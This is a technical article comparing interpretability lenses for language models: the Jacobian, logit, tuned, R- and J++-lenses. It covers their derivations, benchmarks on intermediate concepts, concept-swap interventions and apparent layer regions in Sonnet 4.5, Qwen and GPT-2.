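Take the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and change it by a small vector $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and moves the last-layer state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. If $\delta$ is small enough, the movement at position $t'$ is approximately linear:

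$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

The matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. It differs from text to text because the layers are nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues average it over the positions $t$, over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

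This gives one matrix per layer, the same size as the tuned lens's. To read a state, the lens multiplies it by the matrix and applies the model's own readout:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[\,J_\ell h_\ell\,]\,W_U .$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The formula has no learned offset.

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts preserves a direction's general effects and dilutes its effects on particular prompts. In a hypothetical case, strengthening the "Mars" direction by one unit always strengthens "Mars" at the output by one unit. On questions about colour, which make up 2% of the texts, it also strengthens "red" by five units. The Jacobian of a single colour question would rank "red" above "Mars". In the average, "red" gains only 0.1 units and "Mars" gains 1, so the lens shows the intermediate concept, "Mars".

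A trained map can also learn associations that are absent from the Jacobian. Suppose one coordinate of the state is 1 on colour questions and 0 on other texts, and on exactly those questions a later attention step copies "red" from another position. A map trained to predict the output learns to predict "red" from that coordinate. The Jacobian for the coordinate is zero, because changing it alone does not affect what attention copies.

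Under idealized conditions, the average Jacobian and a regression would give the same matrix. Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, applies to a function $g$ of a normally distributed vector $h$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(h)\,(h-\mu)\big].$$

The left side is an average derivative, as in the Jacobian lens, and the right side is the slope that least squares would fit. The equality fails for real hidden states for two reasons. First, their outlier dimensions make them far from normally distributed. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* to an earlier analysis that relied on the lemma. Second, the final state also depends on other positions, as in the example of the copied "red".

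Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" from the right side of the equation. It averages the states that precede a given word in many passages and adjusts the result for the covariance. In early layers, it sometimes showed the final answer instead of intermediate concepts, as the tuned lens does. This fits the idea that the fault comes from fitting correlations with the output, whether by gradient descent or by a formula.

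For Sonnet 4.5, the default is to measure effects on the next-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that the reference code skips the first 16 positions of each text, whose states have unusual statistics. For each text, fitting requires one forward pass and one backward pass per coordinate of the state, but ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses in Anthropic's tests.

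### Three lenses on six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts: two-step factual questions, non-English prompts, arithmetic, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. They number Sonnet 4.5's layers by percentage of depth, based on 25 evenly spaced layers, so layer 38 is 38% of the way up.

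One of the two-step questions requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens shows "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens predicts the answer's token type from early signals and then shows the most likely token of that type.

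To score the lenses, the researchers counted how often the intermediate concept appeared among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and evocative passages but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the couplets and the evocative passages, where the researchers read the state at a line break or a full stop. The next token after such a mark carries little information about the poem's planned rhyme or the passage's theme, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to show either.

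The ranking reverses when the target is the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens predicts this distribution best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens predicts it worst, with a higher KL divergence from the final output than even the logit lens through most of the network.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Identity | Trained on the final output | Average Jacobian |
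| Mars question | Fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" | "red" from layer 38 | "color", "Mars", "red" |
| Recovering intermediate concepts | Second | Third | First |
| Predicting the next token | Second through most layers | First | Third |

Gurnee and colleagues regard poor next-token prediction as a feature of their lens. That is reasonable if the aim is to find intermediate steps, but then KL divergence and perplexity, the usual scores for lenses, can't show which lens finds those steps best.

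The recovery score counts a hit at any layer, so it measures whether a lens ever shows a concept, not how early. The evidence that the Jacobian lens corrects late-layer bias comes mostly from individual prompts, such as the Mars question, and from layer-by-layer comparisons of the lenses. The Jacobian lens's readings differ greatly from the logit lens's between about layers 38 and 58, where the researchers most often used it to find concepts that the logit lens missed. The readings converge above that range.

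The Jacobian lens also differs from the logit lens by including a state's effects on later positions. An outside reviewer of the Anthropic work noted that versions restricted to the current position recovered intermediate concepts only slightly better than the logit lens. Much of the advantage may therefore come from showing how a state could affect later output, and less from correcting drift. The restricted versions reportedly still gave clearer readings than the logit lens at earlier layers.

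### Replacing an intermediate concept

A concept can appear in a readout without the model using it. To test whether the model used an intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues removed the concept's direction from the states and measured the change in the model's output. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction caused about twice as much KL divergence as removing the direction from the logit lens or tuned lens.

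Part of this difference arises because the Jacobian lens finds directions by their effect on the output, so removing one is likely to disturb the output whatever concept it represents. Swapping concepts is a more specific test because it succeeds only if the model produces one particular new answer.

In one example, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The researchers measured how much of the state lay along the Jacobian lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

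On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions worked less often in all three models.

The spider direction might work only because it contains a trace of the answer, 8. If so, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. When an outside team repeated the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, concept and answer swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts they looked at, so this separation may not hold for every prompt or model. According to Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, which offers fitted lenses for 36 open models, swaps easily push smaller models too far unless the user selects fewer layers.

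Another experiment started from directions found without the lens. For each intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a part made up of at most 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped it from affecting the relevant Jacobian-lens directions.

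Experiments that alter the model's internal states also support the order in which the lens shows intermediate concepts. Given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49. The Jacobian lens ranks 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers replaced states at different depths with states from other sums, the three values affected the answer at depths that matched these readings. A lens that showed 49 throughout would score well on next-token prediction but would not reveal the intermediate steps.

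### Boundaries at 38% and 92%

Readings from the Jacobian lens suggest that Sonnet 4.5's layers fall into three regions, with boundaries near 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle region the workspace. The readings are mostly noise below the workspace, correspond to concepts within it, and become next-token predictions above it.

Five measures change near one or both boundaries:

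| Measure | Below about 38% | 38% to 92% | Above about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers in how token directions are arranged | One block of similar layers | A long block | A small block |
| Next token among the lens's top tokens | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
| Excess kurtosis (high when a few tokens score far above the rest) | Near zero | High | Falls |
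| Same top token at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the token directions span | Small | Most | Rises further |

The agreement among the five measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because all of them use the Jacobian lens. If the lens's matrices fail in the early layers, all five measures can change at the depth where the matrices start to work. Sampling 25 layers also makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and Gurnee and colleagues saw more gradual transitions in some models.

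They warn that the apparently empty first third may be an artefact. The block structure fits two explanations. The early states may contain no concepts that the model uses and a linear readout can find, or they may contain such concepts in a form that the lens can't decode, because it has to summarize the effect of so many remaining layers in one matrix.

The boundary near 38% is where concepts of any kind start to appear in the lens's output, whereas the halfway boundary in the four-stage proposal is where next-token prediction is supposed to begin.

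Other researchers have already adopted the range. In the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give it as the depth at which the lens is most informative in Sonnet 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the same percentages to its 63 fitted layers, which would put the boundaries near layers 24 and 58. Fixing the range in advance prevents researchers from choosing layers that favour their results, but it doesn't show that another model changes at the same depths.

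### What an average Jacobian leaves out

Ostrow and colleagues' theory helps to explain how a lens could miss early content. They show that the strength of an input direction $v$ in the average Jacobian is a product of three factors:

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the last layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect is similar across later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it is similar across contexts.

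A direction can therefore strongly affect the last-layer state in every context and still go undetected by the lens. If it moves that state by one unit in half of all contexts and by one unit the opposite way in the other half, its average effect is zero. The effects of early features could cancel like this if later layers use them differently depending on the rest of the text. In Sonnet 4.5's early layers, the lens's directions span a small share of the dimensions, which is consistent with such cancellation but doesn't prove it.

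Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on four open models. On text not used for fitting, the strongest directions of the average Jacobian scored higher than random directions on all three factors. The average matrix also had quite different properties from the individual Jacobians. These results confirm what the lens selects for, but they don't show how well it recovers intermediate concepts.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a compatible account of the readings, treating the lens as an estimate of the model's later output. They find that its predictions come mainly from the near future and from a small number of concepts. They also propose a modified lens that recovers intermediate concepts more often.

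### Two words mixed at the input

Gurnee and colleagues ran another experiment to check the boundary at 38%, part of which needs no lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A .$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting state $h_\alpha$ lay along the line from the pure state for B to the pure state for A:

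$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}.$$

By definition, $s$ is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, $s$ follows the mixture, so an input with 40% of A gives roughly 0.4. From about layer 38, $s$ stays near 0 or 1 and switches abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$, which means the model now treats the word as one country or the other.

This is the best evidence that something changes in the network itself near 38%, since neither the states nor the formula depends on a lens. The change doesn't have to come from a single layer, because a few mild steps of the same kind can produce a sharp switch. For example, if every layer replaced $s$ with $s^2/(s^2+(1-s)^2)$, a value of 0.4 would become 0.31, then 0.16, then 0.04. The switch stays about equally sharp after layer 38, which is evidence against a gradual build-up through the whole network, but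 25 sampled layers are too few to show exactly how quickly it develops.

The rest of the experiment uses the Jacobian lens. Neither country ranks highly in the first layers. A few layers later, the lens starts to show the country when the input is pure, but not when it is ambiguous. By layer 38, it shows a country even for the most ambiguous mixtures. The early layers are therefore partly readable, since the lens can identify the country in a pure input well before the boundary.

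The experiment also examines a word at its own position. It shows when the model determines what that word is, but provides little evidence about whether early layers hold concepts that appear nowhere in the text.

### The R-lens and earlier concepts

The R-lens, also from 2026, tests whether the noise in early layers comes from how the Jacobian lens computes its matrices. Its developers suspected that errors build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers, so they changed only the rules for the backward pass and kept the model's forward pass and the averaging. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a release of fitted lenses, describes the two as a matched pair because the model's forward values are identical for both.

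Each change replaces a derivative with a simpler multiplier:

- **Normalization:** The R-lens treats the denominator as a constant. Making a state slightly longer doesn't change the output of RMSNorm, so the ordinary Jacobian of RMSNorm sends the state itself to zero. With a fixed denominator, it sends the state to its normalized version.
- **Activation function:** Many feedforward steps use the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant. At $z = -2$, the ordinary derivative is −0.09, while the R-lens uses 0.12, which has the opposite sign.
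- **Products:** Feedforward steps often multiply two signals. If these are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each signal by its derivative and adding the results gives $2\times3 + 3\times2 = 12$. The R-lens halves both derivatives, which brings the total back to 6.

These rules replace each of these operations with a linear one that gives the same output for the actual input. But the matrix no longer measures the effect of a small change, so the usual causal interpretation of the Jacobian doesn't automatically apply.

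The R-lens often shows concepts at much earlier layers than the Jacobian lens. In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens doesn't show it until layer 14. In a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens shows "basketball" at "Jordan" by layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the Jacobian lens. Some concepts appear only in the R-lens. At the word "Verona", it ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th.

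These are selected examples, but the developers also ran tests like Anthropic's on several open models. They counted how often the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens at each layer. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest model of either architecture tested, but it did better in all the larger models, and its advantage grew with model size.

The reading "Japan" at the word "sushi" could reflect a word association that the model never uses to answer the question. To check, the developers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on 30 two-step questions and measured the loss in accuracy. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's. This also held when they removed the direction only in the first half of the layers, except in two smaller models. The early readings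 therefore seem to reflect information that the models use.

The first half of the layers extends past 38%, so this test doesn't isolate the region that looks empty in Sonnet 4.5. The developers also didn't test Sonnet 4.5 itself. Still, early layers can look empty through the Jacobian lens without being empty, which makes it more likely that at least part of the noise in Sonnet 4.5 is an artefact.

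The number of regions also depends on the lens. In Qwen3.6-27B, the layer-similarity measure gives four or five regions with the Jacobian lens but only two or three with the R-lens. The network is the same in both cases, so at least some of the regions must come from how the lenses work.

The J++-lens, a later variant by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, uses the same altered backward pass. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights. The weights are chosen to reveal the intermediate step in labelled tasks, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. This reintroduces training, though on intermediate steps instead of final answers. Better recovery of these steps is therefore partly a result of training, which makes it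 weaker evidence about what the states contain than recovery by an untrained average.

### The GPT-2 test and smaller models

The small GPT-2 test mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts, and the logit lens did better at all but one layer. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-2 test included no intermediate concepts, so it can't show which lens recovers them better.

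Another of its results is that, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats on tokens one to five positions ahead. In GPT-2 medium the gap was 5 to 7 nats, and it was larger for the later tokens than for the first. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the Jacobian lens averages effects on later positions and so would be expected to predict tokens further ahead well. It also counts against a general claim that the lens reveals what a model is about to say, at least in models of this size.

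Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of the original 30 made almost no difference. Skipping the first positions of each text helped much more. The average rank of the correct token in early layers improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

With a stricter cut-off that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the Jacobian lens scored best on next-token rank at 7 of 11 layers. But its top tokens were nearly all commas, spaces and other common filler, with only nine different ones across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions. The scores are weak evidence for the lens, because any readout that favours frequent tokens can do well on next-token rank. The tuned lens's early readings had the same problem.

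The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens may have little drift to correct there. Model size may also matter, since the R-lens's advantage over the Jacobian lens disappears in the smallest models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models hold intermediate concepts in the same form as large ones. The method works beyond Anthropic's own models, as the outside team that worked on Qwen3.6-27B reproduced several of the Anthropic results with a lens fitted on only 25 texts. A fair comparison on GPT-2 would need two-step questions that GPT-2 can answer, so that there is an intermediate concept to find.
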